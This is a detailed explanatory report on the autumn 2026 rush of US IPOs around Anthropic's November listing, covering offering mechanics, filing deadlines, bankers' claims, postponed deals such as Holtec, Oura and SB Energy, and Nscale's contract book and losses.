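# The autumn 2026 rush to list shares in the US before Anthropic

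## How a US listing works, and the calendar for autumn 2026

An initial public offering (IPO) is a company's first sale of shares to the public, after which the shares trade on a stock exchange. Two US offerings in 2026 were far larger than any in earlier years. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket, satellite and AI company, raised about $75 billion in June. The previous record was the $29.4 billion that the oil company Saudi Aramco raised in 2019, according to Michigan Public's *SpaceX blasts off with a record-breaking $75 billion IPO* (2026). Anthropic, the developer of the Claude AI models, followed on 19 November with an offering of about $81 billion.

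In late August and September, between those two listings, companies including the cloud-computing firm Nscale, the power supplier Aggreko and the smart-ring maker Oura prepared to list in the US in the weeks around Anthropic's expected date. The press called it a rush, though several of the companies never listed.

A Bloomberg story of 31 August, carried by Advisor Perspectives, said that companies were rushing to list before Anthropic and that some were struggling to get large investors' attention with such a big offering approaching. It added that the 14 companies that had rushed to list before SpaceX had done badly since. How believable these claims are depends partly on how early a company has to commit to a date, whose money it needs, and what else was on the calendar.

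### From the draft to the first trade

A company that wants to list hires investment banks as underwriters, which buy its new shares and resell them to investors. Anthropic was already talking to banks in March, when Bloomberg's *Claude AI Maker Anthropic Considers IPO as Soon as October* (2026) gave the first date for its listing. The company then writes a registration statement (Form S-1 for a US company, usually F-1 for a foreign one) with its accounts, a description of the business and a long list of risks. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, reviews the document and sends comments, and the company responds with amended versions.

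A company can file early drafts confidentially and work through the regulator's comments before it discloses its finances, according to a Reuters report in KSL, *Analysis-Anthropic IPO stands alone as AI market jitters sideline others*. Filing this way commits the company to very little. When Anthropic (2026) announced its confidential draft on 1 June, it gave no share count or price and said only that it now had "the option to go public" once the SEC had finished. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026) reported that the debut could come as soon as the autumn. Some of the companies named as autumn candidates had filed only confidentially, which is weak evidence that a listing is near.

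Meanwhile, the company meets investors and analysts. By 21 August, Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, had led investor briefings that avoided the question of valuation, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Companies typically leave a few weeks between meeting analysts and publishing the prospectus, the part of the registration statement written for investors, according to the Reuters story *Anthropic IPO launch said to shift towards mid-October*, published in Gulf Times (2026).

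A company that has filed confidentially must make its registration statement public at least 15 days before the roadshow, the days or weeks in which the company and its banks present the offering and collect orders. Anthropic filed its public S-1 on 26 October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Terms Remain Open Ahead of Expected Mid-November Debut* (2026), so its roadshow could begin on 10 November at the earliest. The first public version usually has no price. The company adds a price range in a later amendment, when marketing begins. Anthropic's amendment of 2 November still had no price, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Leaves Valuation Undecided Ahead of Nasdaq Listing* (2026).

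During the roadshow the banks build a "book" of orders, each for a number of shares or a sum of money and sometimes with a maximum price. The orders are not binding until the SEC declares the registration statement effective. Investors who expect the banks to fill only part of their orders tend to ask for more than they want, so the book for a popular deal overstates demand. SpaceX's book came to more than $250 billion for $75 billion of shares, according to Reuters' *SpaceX IPO haul rises to $85.7 billion after underwriters exercise greenshoe* (2026).

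The last steps of a listing happen quickly. On 18 November the SEC declared Anthropic's registration statement effective and the company set its offer price. Trading was due to start on 19 November, and closing, when the shares and the money change hands, was due on 20 November (Anthropic, 2026). The price was $83, above the range of $70 to $78 that Compton (2026) reported in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, blowing past target range*. Only investors to whom the banks allot shares pay the offer price. Everyone else pays the market price once trading starts, and SpaceX's shares rose 19% on their first day. A return measured from the offer price can therefore look much better than what an ordinary buyer earned.

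Founders, employees and earlier investors normally sign a lock-up, a promise not to sell their shares for a set time, often 180 days. Only a small part of the company trades at first, and a larger number of shares can reach the market when the lock-up ends. Some existing owners may sell shares in the offering itself. In Anthropic's offering, they sold 23.6 million of the 980 million shares, and the company received none of that money. Totals for "money raised" differ partly because only some sources count these shares.

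They differ more because of the over-allotment option, or "greenshoe". The banks sell investors more shares than the basic offering contains, usually up to 15% more, and hold an option for about 30 days to buy the extra shares from the company at the offer price. They use the option if the market price rises. If it falls below the offer price, they can let the option lapse and buy the shares in the market instead, which somewhat supports the price.

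SpaceX sold 555,555,555 shares at $135 when it priced its offering, for a total of $75.0 billion. The banks then bought all 83,333,333 optional shares, according to SpaceX's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Closing of Initial Public Offering* (2026), which raised the total to 638,888,888 shares and $86.25 billion. Bloomberg uses that total and prints it as $86.2 billion. SpaceX put its gross proceeds at "approximately $85.7 billion", and Reuters repeated the company's number. SpaceX did not explain the difference of about half a billion dollars. The banks' fees would be about the right size, but "gross" ordinarily means before fees, so that explanation is a guess. Anthropic's $81 billion is a figure at pricing, so the comparable SpaceX figure is $75 billion.

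### Who buys

Most of the money in a large IPO comes from institutions. Long-only funds, such as mutual funds and pension managers, buy shares to hold them and do not bet on prices falling. Sovereign wealth funds invest a state's money, often in very large amounts and for decades. Hedge funds trade faster, and some sell the shares they are allotted within days if the price has jumped. Individuals usually get a smaller portion, though SpaceX made an unusual effort to reach them. *SpaceX $75 billion IPO*, by Davis Polk, the law firm that advised the underwriters, lists offers to individual investors in Canada, Australia, Japan, the United Kingdom and eight countries of continental Europe.

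The banks care most about getting early orders from long-only and sovereign funds. An order from a well-regarded fund that names a price helps the banks set the price range. It also reassures other investors. A hedge fund is more willing to buy if it believes that long-term investors will take the shares it later sells. In a $1 billion offering, ten orders of $50 million cover half the shares, and a company that cannot get meetings with those ten investors may have to accept a lower price or wait.

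People preparing other offerings told Bloomberg in August that long-term investors and sovereign funds were hard to reach with Anthropic's IPO so close. Their complaint was about attention. A fund manager with plenty of cash may still have no week free to study a ring maker's prospectus, and the ring maker can solve that problem by moving its date. Moving the date by a week or two does little good if the fund is holding back cash for Anthropic. By 22 October, two people were telling Reuters that other companies did not want to compete with Anthropic for attention or capital.

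### Why the dates bunched

US share sales slow down in late August and pick up again after Labor Day, which fell on 7 September. Companies dislike pricing shares when a vote may move the whole market, so the midterm elections for Congress on 3 November left them eight weeks. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, met in mid-September, and its interest rate decisions affect what investors will pay for shares, especially in companies whose profits are far in the future. A one-week roadshow starting the day after Labor Day would have ended around the time of that meeting. Rob Stowe, who runs share offerings in the Americas for Barclays, expected plenty of activity "concentrated into a few windows".

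Under the 15-day rule, a company that wanted to start its roadshow on 8 September had to file publicly by 24 August. Aggreko and the solar and battery company CoVolt Power both filed publicly in August.

The age of a company's accounts set another limit. Financial statements in an IPO filing may generally be no more than 134 days old, both when the company files and when the registration statement becomes effective, according to Deloitte's *2.4 Financial Statement Periods Presented*. Lawyers call older accounts "stale". Accounts to 30 June reached 134 days on Wednesday 11 November, which was Veterans Day, an SEC holiday. Latham & Watkins' *STALENESS CALCULATOR FOR US ISSUERS* moves a cutoff that falls on a holiday to the next business day, so the last day for June accounts was Thursday 12 November. Accounts to 31 March had gone stale after 12 August. A company with fresh half-year figures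 therefore had three months to use them, and the holiday and the election took up a good part of that time.

Liz Dunshee writes on TheCorporateCounsel.net that a filing must reach the SEC by 5:30 p.m. Eastern time on the last day. She adds that the practical limit may come sooner, because auditors can give the banks their usual assurance about later changes in the accounts only up to 134 days after the last period they audited or reviewed. The 6 November date on the law firm Cooley's 2026 calendar applies to larger companies that are already listed, which have a shorter limit. Foreign companies filing an F-1 have looser limits. In May, the SEC proposed simplifying the rules on the age of accounts (*Semiannual Reporting*, 2026). The parallel rule for smaller companies still had the 135-day threshold in mid-August (CustomsMobile, *Age of financial statements*).

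All of this would have crowded September and October even if Anthropic had stayed private. In June, Arnaud Blanchard of Morgan Stanley expected companies to bring second-half offerings forward into the third quarter, citing the midterms, according to 杨 (2026), in *SpaceX领衔，美国上半年股票发售额达2510亿美元，创历史新高*. A busy September is therefore poor evidence that Anthropic made anyone hurry. Better evidence would be a company that changed its date because of news about Anthropic, or bankers who said a client had done so.

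### Anthropic's moving date

Companies trying to plan around Anthropic were planning around a date that kept changing.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 March | Bloomberg reports that Anthropic is considering an IPO as soon as October |
| 1 June | Anthropic submits its draft S-1 confidentially |
| 11–15 June | SpaceX prices its shares on the 11th, starts trading on the 12th and closes the offering, with the full over-allotment option, on the 15th |
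| 21 August | People familiar with the plans expect a public filing as soon as the end of August and an offering at least as large as SpaceX's, in The Philadelphia Inquirer |
| 4 September | Sources tell Reuters that the public filing has moved to late September and marketing to mid-October at the earliest, with a listing days before the election, in Gulf Times |
| 18 September | The *Wall Street Journal* reports a further move, to November |
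| 22 October | Reuters expects a public filing as early as late October and marketing in the week of 9 November, in KSL |
| 26 October | Anthropic files its S-1 publicly |
| 18–19 November | Anthropic prices its shares and starts trading the next day |

No one gave Reuters a definite reason for the first delay. Anthropic was still arranging a $15 billion credit line, and the analysts' meetings were to follow that, so some preparation was unfinished. Reuters also noted that companies often adjust their IPO schedules.

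One reported reason for the move to November is that some of Anthropic's advisers thought the later date would give the company time to show third-quarter figures as proof of its competitive position, according to IT之家's *Anthropic计划将IPO推迟至11月，上市估值约2万亿美元* (2026), a Chinese summary of the *Journal*'s report. 新浪网's *Anthropic推迟IPO至11月 考虑IPO前推新模型应战OpenAI* (2026) adds that Anthropic's rival OpenAI had released a new model, Astra, in September. Both accounts rely on the same anonymous sources, so they count as one. Those sources also said that Anthropic had settled on November before a former researcher's public warning set off a debate about the speed of AI development, which would mean that the debate did not cause the delay.

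The accounting rule fits this explanation. The third quarter ended on 30 September, a company needs some weeks to prepare its figures, and the election took up the start of November. Once the date had moved past 12 November, Anthropic had to include newer accounts, because the June ones went stale six days before its registration statement became effective.

Each delay to Anthropic's listing gave the other companies more time. In late August they expected its prospectus within days, but after 18 September they had until November. If Anthropic's date had been the only thing holding them back, more of them should have listed in the extra weeks. Instead, by 22 October, Reuters reported that Anthropic was the only technology IPO left on the autumn calendar, after rising interest rates and a selloff in AI companies' shares and bonds had led others to delay.

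## Which companies filed, listed or postponed, and what bankers said about timing

Most of the direct evidence that companies hurried because of Anthropic comes from statements by bankers and advisers, nearly all made in the two weeks around Labor Day. The companies' later actions only partly match those statements.

### What bankers and advisers said

The main complaint in Bloomberg's 31 August story, that long-term investors were hard to reach, came from unnamed people working on other offerings. They were well placed to know, because they arrange the meetings with funds and hear the refusals. But they also had a reason to favor this explanation, because it is easier to tell a client that a fund is busy with Anthropic than that the fund thinks the shares are overpriced.

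The bankers Bloomberg named said less about Anthropic than the reporters did. In the text Advisor Perspectives carried, Stowe of Barclays expected "a very busy September and creeping into October", but the obstacles he listed were the Federal Reserve's meeting and the election. Eddie Molloy, who co-heads global share offerings at Morgan Stanley, said so much money was going into AI infrastructure, aerospace and defence that small and mid-sized companies outside those themes struggled for "buyside focus", meaning investors' attention. Those companies would probably have the same difficulty in any month, so it gives them no particular reason to choose September.

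杨's Chinese account of the same reporting, *Anthropic超级IPO在即，美国IPO市场掀起“抢跑潮”*, includes comments from two more bankers. Doug Adams, who co-heads global share offerings at Citi, expected six or more companies to raise over $1 billion each between Labor Day and the election. He said large companies were considering both market conditions and when a listing would suit them. J.D. Moriarty, who runs technology share offerings at Bank of America, said the bank would advise a smaller company to be more cautious, because investors with so many large deals to choose from would probably ignore a small one.

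Underwriters earn most of their fee only when an offering closes, and a client decides faster if it believes the window for listing is about to close. A bank therefore benefits from saying that the autumn will be busy and the windows short, even when it is true. Moriarty's advice would lose his bank business if small companies followed it, so it deserves somewhat more weight. It supports the idea that large offerings take attention from small ones, though he blamed the number of large deals and did not single out Anthropic's.

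Lise Buyer, founder of Class V Group, a consultancy for companies preparing to go public, disagreed that there was a race. In Bloomberg's *AI-Driven IPO Wave Set to Accompany Anthropic Listing* on 9 September, she said that "nobody is particularly trying to time around Anthropic", because timing is always uncertain, and that most companies were busy getting their numbers in order. Buyer advises companies but does not sell their shares, so she hears their reasons directly and probably gains less from any particular date than the bankers who do. However, she can speak only for the companies she knows.

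Buyer spoke five days after news of Anthropic's first delay came out, and the delay made planning around the company's listing date look riskier than it had on 31 August. She and Bloomberg's unnamed sources may both have been right when they spoke.

Ajay Shah, who chairs technology investment banking at Deutsche Bank, told Bloomberg in the same story that data centres, power cooling and consumer health would interest investors. His comment was close to a sales pitch. Within three weeks Oura, the best-known consumer health candidate, had postponed its listing.

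Bill Smith founded Renaissance Capital, which researches IPOs and runs a fund that holds recently listed shares. The day before Bloomberg reported that Anthropic was speeding up other listings, Smith (2026) wrote in *US IPO Weekly Winners & Losers* that the autumn pipeline was "building slower than expected", with about a dozen sizable deals in it. He thought a giant IPO such as Anthropic's could slow other listings, as he had also said of SpaceX's, although a strong market might tempt companies to try to list anyway.

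None of these people named a company that had changed its date because of Anthropic. A company that cannot get a meeting with investors in early September may bring its offering forward, but it may also wait or keep its original date.

Data centre companies had other reasons to hurry. Ke Yan, head of research at the Singapore firm Shenton Research, advised them that "the earlier the better", because uncertainty raises the cost of their debt and delays their power connections and financing. Wang and Ngui (2026), in *Analysis-Data center IPO hopefuls brave tougher market as investor scrutiny grows*, added that a worsening market gave such companies an incentive to list while they still could. By then, 25 September, Anthropic had already moved its listing to November.

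### What became of the candidates

The table below covers the main autumn candidates. Amounts marked "est." come from Renaissance Capital's *Fall 2026 US IPO Preview* (2026) or its weekly review of filings from 31 August to 4 September (Renaissance Capital, 2026). Most are an outside firm's guesses, made before the companies gave a price range.

| Company | Business | Public filing | Planned raise | Outcome by 6 December |
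|---|---|---|---|---|
| EG Group (as Cumberland Farms) | Convenience stores | 2 July | Not announced | Postponed by 4 October; takeover proposal reported on 24 October |
| Holtec Nuclear | Nuclear equipment and reactors | 10 July | $750–900 million | Postponed in mid-September |
| CoVolt Power | Solar and battery construction | 21 August | $200 million (est.) | No price, listing or postponement reported |
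| Aggreko | Temporary power | 24 August | $1.5 billion (est.) | See the section on Oura and Aggreko |
| Orion180 | Home and flood insurance | By 30 August | $240 million (amount raised) | Listed in mid-September |
| SB Energy | Power and data centres | 1 September | $5 billion (est.) | Postponed in the week of 21 September |
| Oura | Smart rings | Early September | $2.5 billion (est.) | Postponed on 29 September |
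| Accelevation | Power equipment for data centres | Week of 31 August | $800 million (est.) | Listed on 30 September, raising $540 million |
| Bamboo Insurance | Home insurance | By 14 September | Valuation of $3.24 billion sought | Postponed by 22 September |
| Nscale | AI cloud computing | Not by 31 August | Not announced by then | See the next section |
| Switch | Data centres | Confidential only, August | Up to $10 billion | No public filing or listing reported |
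| Inspire Brands | Restaurants | Confidential only, May | Not announced | No public filing or listing reported |

Bloomberg named seven companies besides Anthropic on 31 August. At least five of them, Oura, SB Energy, CoVolt, Switch and Inspire, had no reported listing by 6 December. Orion180 and Accelevation did list, but they were not among the seven, and each raised well under $1 billion.

Holtec came closer to listing than the other companies that halted their plans. Reuters' *Holtec Nuclear Corporation files for US IPO* (2026) dates its public filing to 10 July, when Anthropic's public filing was still thought to be months away. Holtec opened its roadshow on 8 September, offering 50 million shares at $15 to $18. World Nuclear News' *Holtec postpones planned stock market launch* (2026) reported on 17 September that the company had postponed the listing "due to market conditions". In an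 interview with the *Financial Times*, Holtec's chief executive, Kris Singh, blamed a market turn against data centres, which investors associated with nuclear power, and called it "a perfect storm".

Four days after postponing its IPO, Holtec disclosed a problem at the Palisades nuclear plant in Michigan, which it is bringing back into service. A fuel assembly had tilted during loading, and the work had to pause while Holtec prepared a plan to retrieve it, according to Moltzen (2026), in *Holtec Postponed Its IPO*. The timing does not show that the fault influenced the decision to postpone, but the news would have been awkward during a roadshow or the first week of trading.

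CoVolt's status is less certain. It filed on 21 August with nine banks and no price range, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *CoVolt Power (KVLT) files S-1 for NYSE IPO with a nine-bank syndicate* (2026). Nine days later Smith named it among the companies ready to launch after Labor Day. No report of a price or a first trade followed, and a New York Stock Exchange listing with nine banks would almost certainly have been reported. CoVolt most likely waited, since a company that never opens its roadshow has no need to announce a postponement. If its latest accounts ran to 30 June, as the filing date suggests, they became too old to use for a listing after 12 November, and it will need newer ones.

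No report shows that Switch or Inspire ever filed publicly. Reuters' *Data center firm Switch confidentially files for US IPO, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) reported Switch's confidential filing on 7 August. Telecompaper's *Data centre operator Switch targets USD 80 bln IPO valuation* reported that Switch could raise up to $10 billion, as early as the fourth quarter, at a valuation close to $80 billion including debt. Bloomberg reported in July that Switch had also started a private funding round and might seek a valuation approaching $50 billion including debt. A company that can raise money privately has less need to accept a poor price from the public market. In late September one person told Wang and Ngui that Switch would launch its offering after DayOne, a Singapore-based data centre operator that hoped to raise as much as $5 billion in November. By 22 October, though, Reuters counted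 Anthropic as the only technology IPO left for the autumn, so DayOne's plan had apparently been delayed as well.

Bloomberg thought Inspire Brands, which owns Dunkin' and Arby's, might list before the election. In September its chief executive, Paul Brown, went on medical leave with a head injury, and on 30 November the company announced that Scott Murphy, the interim chief, would replace him. A spokesperson had no immediate update on the offering (Wenk, 2026, *Inspire Brands names Scott Murphy as CEO, succeeding Paul Brown*). Investors in a roadshow expect to meet the person who will run the company, and from September to November Inspire could not say who that would be. This alone could explain why Inspire had not listed, regardless of Anthropic or market conditions.

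EG Group's US business, Cumberland Farms, filed publicly on 2 July, according to 东方财富网's *EG集团旗下坎伯兰农场申请美国IPO* (2026). It updated its accounts in the week of 31 August, which put it in position for a September launch, but by early October it had postponed. Later that month the Canadian retailer Alimentation Couche-Tard proposed to buy the business for $7.5 billion to $8 billion, according to Reuters' *Couche-Tard proposes up to $8 billion offer for Cumberland Farms* (2026), which cited *The Times*. Owners often prepare a listing and a sale at the same time and take the better offer. The bid was reported about three weeks after the postponement, so the failed listing may have led to it, or the two sides may already have been talking.

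The filing dates are weak evidence of a sudden rush. CoVolt filed on the day The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that Anthropic planned to file by the end of August. Aggreko filed on the next business day, the last that allowed a roadshow on 8 September. Drafting a registration statement and answering the SEC's comments usually takes months, so neither company can have been reacting to that report. They could have been reacting to older news, since the press had been reporting an October date for Anthropic since March. If so, they planned around Anthropic from the spring rather than rushing to file.

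### Filings and listings compared with earlier years

Initial filings did not show a rush in August 2026. Renaissance Capital counted 16 that month, eight of them to raise $50 million or more, and August tied with February as the slowest month of the year. The firm's chart of monthly filings appears to show 22 in July 2026 and 35 in August 2025. The chart has no month labels, but it appears to run from January 2025 to August 2026, because the two lowest bars would then fall on the tariff shock of April 2025 and the government shutdown that autumn.

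Renaissance Capital described August's eight larger filings as only slightly below the count in August 2025, although total filings had fallen by more than half. Nearly all of the decline therefore came from very small companies, which would not have competed with Anthropic for sovereign wealth funds' money. The number of filings by companies large enough to care about Anthropic's date looks ordinary for August.

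The week of 31 August looks more like a rush. Eight companies filed, half as many as in all of August, and Renaissance Capital's estimates for them total about $9 billion, including $7.5 billion for SB Energy and Oura. Under the 15-day rule, a company that filed on 1 September could open its roadshow on the 16th, about when the Federal Reserve was meeting, and finish before October. That schedule avoids both the Fed and an Anthropic listing in October, so it fits either motive. Even this pace was not unusual for the season, since eight filings a week would come to about 34 in a month and September 2025 had 39.

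Completed listings slowed sharply in October, when only nine companies went public, seven of them in biopharma, according to Institutional Investor's *It’s Biopharma or Bust for the IPO Market*. Renaissance Capital's *October IPO Market Update* (2025) recorded 22 in October 2025, close to the ten-year average of 21, while a government shutdown was disrupting the SEC's work. Six companies went public in one week of that month, according to Renaissance Capital's *US IPO Weekly Recap 6 IPOs debut pipeline grows despite government shutdown* (2025). October is usually the busiest month of the fourth quarter, according to Renaissance Capital's *US IPO Weekly Winners & Losers* (2025).

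Tiny companies also account for much of the fall from 22 listings in October 2025 to nine in October 2026. Only six of the 22 raised $100 million or more, and only eight listings did in October 2024. Biotech IPOs in 2026 had raised $329 million on average by late August, according to 杨. If most of the seven biopharma companies raised over $100 million, then October 2026 had about as many substantial listings as the two previous Octobers. The fall in total listings overstates how far the market had closed. The large offerings from other industries that bankers had talked about in August were missing.

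By 10 November, companies had priced 121 IPOs in 2026, 36% fewer than by the same point in 2025. That implies about 189 by that point in 2025, and Renaissance Capital's *US IPO Market 2025 Annual Review* (2025) counted 202 for the full year. The total money raised in 2026 still reached a record because a few offerings were so large.

On 8 September Renaissance Capital forecast another 40 to 70 sizable IPOs by the end of the year, raising more than $125 billion and bringing the year's total to about 200 offerings. It added that the result depended on when a few giant companies listed. The total is very unlikely to rise from 121 to 200, because that would take 79 listings in the last seven weeks of the year, after a month with nine. The forecast for sizable IPOs looks only slightly more likely to be met. Only 24 companies had recent public filings for $50 million or more when it was made, so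 it relied on many others that had filed confidentially or not at all, and several of the largest of the 24 postponed. The forecast for the amount raised came closer, because Anthropic's $81 billion is almost two-thirds of $125 billion.

October had two listings outside biopharma, and the first IPOs of November came after the election. For Adams's forecast of six to be right, at least four companies would have had to list in the three weeks after Labor Day, unless a biopharma company raised over $1 billion. SB Energy and Oura, two of the largest candidates for those weeks, did not list then.

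Moriarty and Molloy expected small companies to have the hardest time, but biopharma companies with little or no profit kept listing, as did Orion180 and Accelevation, while Oura and SB Energy postponed offerings estimated at $2.5 billion and $5 billion. Being large and fashionable gave companies little protection, though small companies may have had trouble that never became public, as CoVolt's silence suggests.

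### Why companies postponed

Holtec and Bamboo both cited "market conditions", which could cover almost any cause. Four narrower explanations were circulating by early October, and each fits some of the companies better than others.

The Federal Reserve raised its interest rate in September, and government bond yields climbed that month. Ecorazzi's *Wall Street’s IPO Market Loses Momentum as Investors Become More Selective* (2026), which relays a *Financial Times* report on the slowdown, noted that higher borrowing costs lead investors to prefer current earnings to distant growth. Higher rates directly affect data centre developers, which borrow heavily for buildings that may take years to pay off. Yet biopharma companies, which also depend on distant profits, made up most of that autumn's listings. If rates had been the main cause of the slowdown, these companies should have been among the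 first to stop listing. Investors did mark down their shares somewhat after they had raised their money. By 10 November, only two of the seven that listed in October were trading above their offer price.

Doubts about AI spending plausibly explain why SB Energy and Holtec postponed their listings. Both delayed after investors balked, according to a *New York Times* report summarised on 22 September in *AI-related IPOs postponed as investors grow cautious* (Goswami, 2026). In the same week, a dispute between the software company Oracle and the investment firm Blue Owl threatened to delay a data centre project in New Mexico. Investors were still willing to fund some AI spending, though. Goswami reported healthy demand for bonds that SoftBank, which backs SB Energy, was selling to pay for its investment in OpenAI. Buyers of SB Energy shares had to believe the company was worth about $60 billion,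 whereas bondholders want to be repaid with interest.

These doubts did not stop Accelevation, which makes power distribution equipment for data centres, from listing. On 22 September, with SB Energy's roadshow already on hold, it set terms that valued it at up to $5.37 billion, according to KSL's *AI infrastructure firm Accelevation targets up to $5.4 billion valuation*. It began trading on 30 September, the day after Oura postponed, having raised $540 million, according to Law360's *Kirkland-Led Data Center Infrastructure Firm Prices $540M IPO*. Yan's test was whether a data centre company's demand was "contracted and already energised, or only planned". Kennedy, an analyst at Renaissance Capital, similarly told ION Analytics that when fear about AI rises, early-stage companies pull back first, while mature and profitable ones still come to market. SB Energy fits that pattern, since most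 of its business was still to be built. Holtec fits it less well because it was profitable, though its sales had fallen by about a quarter in its latest financial year.

High asking prices explain more than doubts about AI do in the cases of a home insurer, a ring maker and a chain of convenience stores. *Since SpaceX’s debut, hopes of a blockbuster IPO season* (Grice, 2026) quotes Renaissance Capital's analysts, who wrote that after a strong second quarter companies had prepared deals with "price expectations that look too high for today's choppier market".

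Bamboo is the clearest example. The private equity firm CVC bought control of it in 2025 at a valuation of $1.75 billion, and in September 2026 Bamboo sought a valuation of $3.24 billion, 85% higher. Orion180, another home insurer, had listed the week before and was trading below its offer price, according to Claims Journal's *CVC-Backed Home Insurance Firm Bamboo Said to Postpone IPO* (2026). Funds considering Bamboo could instead buy shares in Orion180 for less than its IPO investors had just paid. Holtec is a weaker example. On the day its roadshow opened, Renaissance Capital still listed the deal at $2 billion, more than twice what Holtec could raise within its price range, so the company may already have scaled back the deal before giving up on it.

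Asking prices also help to explain why companies postponed instead of cutting the price and listing. Owners who can wait often do so rather than sell at a price well below an earlier valuation. CVC, SoftBank and EG's owners did not need the money that month. Oura said that demand was strong, and its chief executive, Tom Hale, called choosing the moment a "luxury", according to Telecompaper's *Oura postpones share offering amid IPO market uncertainty*.

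The fourth explanation was problems specific to individual companies. Two people told Reuters that SB Energy had to answer further questions from the SEC. It could not have sold shares until the regulator was satisfied, whatever investors thought of the price. Inspire's change of chief executive was another such problem.

The companies did not cite Anthropic as a reason for postponing. Holtec, Bamboo and Oura all cited the market, although blaming Anthropic would have been less embarrassing than most explanations. The timing also counts against Anthropic as the main cause. Holtec's roadshow had about five clear weeks before the earliest Anthropic could start marketing, and Bamboo, SB Energy and Oura all stopped in the days around or after the report that Anthropic had moved to November.

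The run of biopharma listings is the best evidence on the other side. These companies sell shares mainly to specialist funds, many of which already own some before the IPO. According to Institutional Investor, three investors, including a biotech fund run by Janus Henderson, together owned about 30% of Lycia Therapeutics before it listed on 22 October. Such companies hardly need the large general funds that were studying Anthropic. If those funds were short of time or saving their cash, most of the companies still listing would have been in biopharma. However, high prices and doubts about AI would have had much the same effect, since neither had much to do with drug development.

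## Nscale and SB Energy: AI infrastructure companies

Nscale and SB Energy planned to sell shares before building most of the data centres that were meant to justify their valuations. Both had signed contracts worth several times the valuations they sought, but needed far more money than their IPOs would raise. SB Energy is building mainly for OpenAI and SoftBank. Nscale was relying on payments from Anthropic, its biggest customer, while competing with it for investors.

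### Nscale's business and asking price

Nscale, a London company founded in 2024, is a "neocloud": it builds data centres, fills them with Nvidia's AI chips and rents out the computing power. *Data center builder Nscale files for IPO after multibillion-dollar Anthropic deal* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that when Nscale filed for its IPO it had five working sites in Ireland, Norway and Portugal, four of them shared with other organisations. It was working on 11 more projects besides its flagship campus in West Virginia. It had installed about 25,000 graphics processors, compared with 461,000 that it described as "active and contracted".

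In March, Nscale raised $2 billion at a valuation of $14.6 billion from investors including Nvidia, Citadel and Dell (Nscale, 2026). Sheryl Sandberg, formerly of Meta, and Nick Clegg, a former British deputy prime minister, joined its board. By late September, a valuation of $35 billion was under discussion, 2.4 times the March figure, though The Week's *Nscale’s $35bn IPO* (2026) described the company's potential as still untested. Bloomberg had reported in August that Nscale wanted to raise up to $3 billion, which would mean selling about 9% of the company at a $35 billion valuation.

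Nscale filed its S-1 publicly on Friday 18 September, the day the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Anthropic had moved its own listing to November. Under the 15-day rule, Nscale could open its roadshow on Monday 5 October, four weeks before the election and five weeks before Anthropic could start marketing.

Nscale may have timed its filing to list before Anthropic, but it also had a good reason to file quickly whoever else was listing, because its order book had just doubled. It was presenting investors with about $51 billion of contracts in early August and about $103 billion a month later, according to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia-Backed Nscale Touts $103 Billion Contract Book Ahead of IPO*. Most of the increase came from a single deal with Anthropic in late August. The deal did not create the plan to list, since Bloomberg reported the $3 billion target five days before the first news of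 the contract, but it may have led Nscale to choose September.

### From contracts to revenue

Nscale's $103 billion is "total contract value", the sum that customers have agreed to pay over the full length of their contracts. Revenue, which a company can record only as it provides the service, is much smaller. Nscale also reports a figure for "active" contracts, apparently those under which customers are already using the computers. The August figures below come from EconoTimes' *Nscale Filing Puts $103.4 Billion in Active and Contracted TCV* (2026), and the others come from Dina's *Nscale’s IPO filing shows $5.5bn of debt* (2026).

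| | End of 2025 | 31 August 2026 | 12 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active contracts | $0.5 billion | $2.6 billion | $6.4 billion |
| All signed contracts | $38.0 billion | $103.4 billion | $105.8 billion |
| Active share of the total | 1.3% | 2.5% | 6.0% |

Between August and November, Nscale's active contracts grew by $3.8 billion, more than its total contracts did, so it was putting old orders into service faster than it was signing new ones. But 94% of the total still depended on capacity that customers were not yet using.

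The contracts last 5.7 years on average, so they would bring in about $18 billion a year once everything is running. Nscale recorded revenue of $140.6 million in the first half of 2026 and expects $307.5 million for the first nine months. Third-quarter revenue would therefore be about $167 million, more than in the whole first half. At that rate, annual revenue would be $668 million, and it would have to grow 27-fold to reach $18 billion.

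Losses also grew, but more slowly than revenue. Nscale lost $1.02 billion in the first half, or about $7 for every dollar of revenue, and roughly $670 million in the third quarter, or about $4 for every dollar. Companies adding sites this fast normally lose money because they hire staff and rent space before customers start paying. Investors therefore had to judge Nscale almost entirely on whether it could build what it had promised, and on time.

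Nscale's record on forecasts gave them little help. The Information's *Nscale Crashes the Big Leagues of Data Center Developers* reported in March that the company forecast revenue of $1.5 billion for 2026 and $30 billion for 2027. To reach the 2026 figure, Nscale would need about $1.2 billion in the last quarter, seven times its third-quarter revenue. The 2027 figure looks out of reach, since all the contracts signed by September would yield only $18 billion a year at full operation. The Information's *How Nscale’s Unbuilt Data Centers Undercut Its $35 Billion IPO Pitch* made the general objection at the end of September, when Nscale still hoped to list within weeks.

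### The Anthropic contract

Anthropic agreed to pay about $44.6 billion over six years, an average of $7.4 billion a year, for about 460 megawatts of computing capacity at Monarch, Nscale's West Virginia campus. The deal makes up 43% of the value of all contracts Nscale had signed by the end of August. Microsoft and Google had already turned it down, according to The Next Web's *AI cloud firm Nscale seeking $3.5B in pre-IPO financing* (2026). The chips are due to start serving Anthropic in late 2027, Verdict reported, so a shareholder who bought in October 2026 would have waited about a year for the first revenue from Nscale's largest contract.

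Monarch is expensive partly because it will generate all its own electricity. The full campus and its power plant would cost about $71 billion, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain’s Nscale*. Building Anthropic's part alone requires at least $30 billion more than Nscale has. In mid-November nobody had committed to provide that money, Rijo (2026) reported in *Nscale loses $1.02bn in six months*.

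Lenders have been willing to finance Nscale for smaller amounts. On 31 August Nscale (2026) announced loans of about $3 billion, a tenth of what Monarch needs, for sites in Texas and North Carolina. The loans have investment-grade ratings, which rating agencies give to borrowers they consider unlikely to default.

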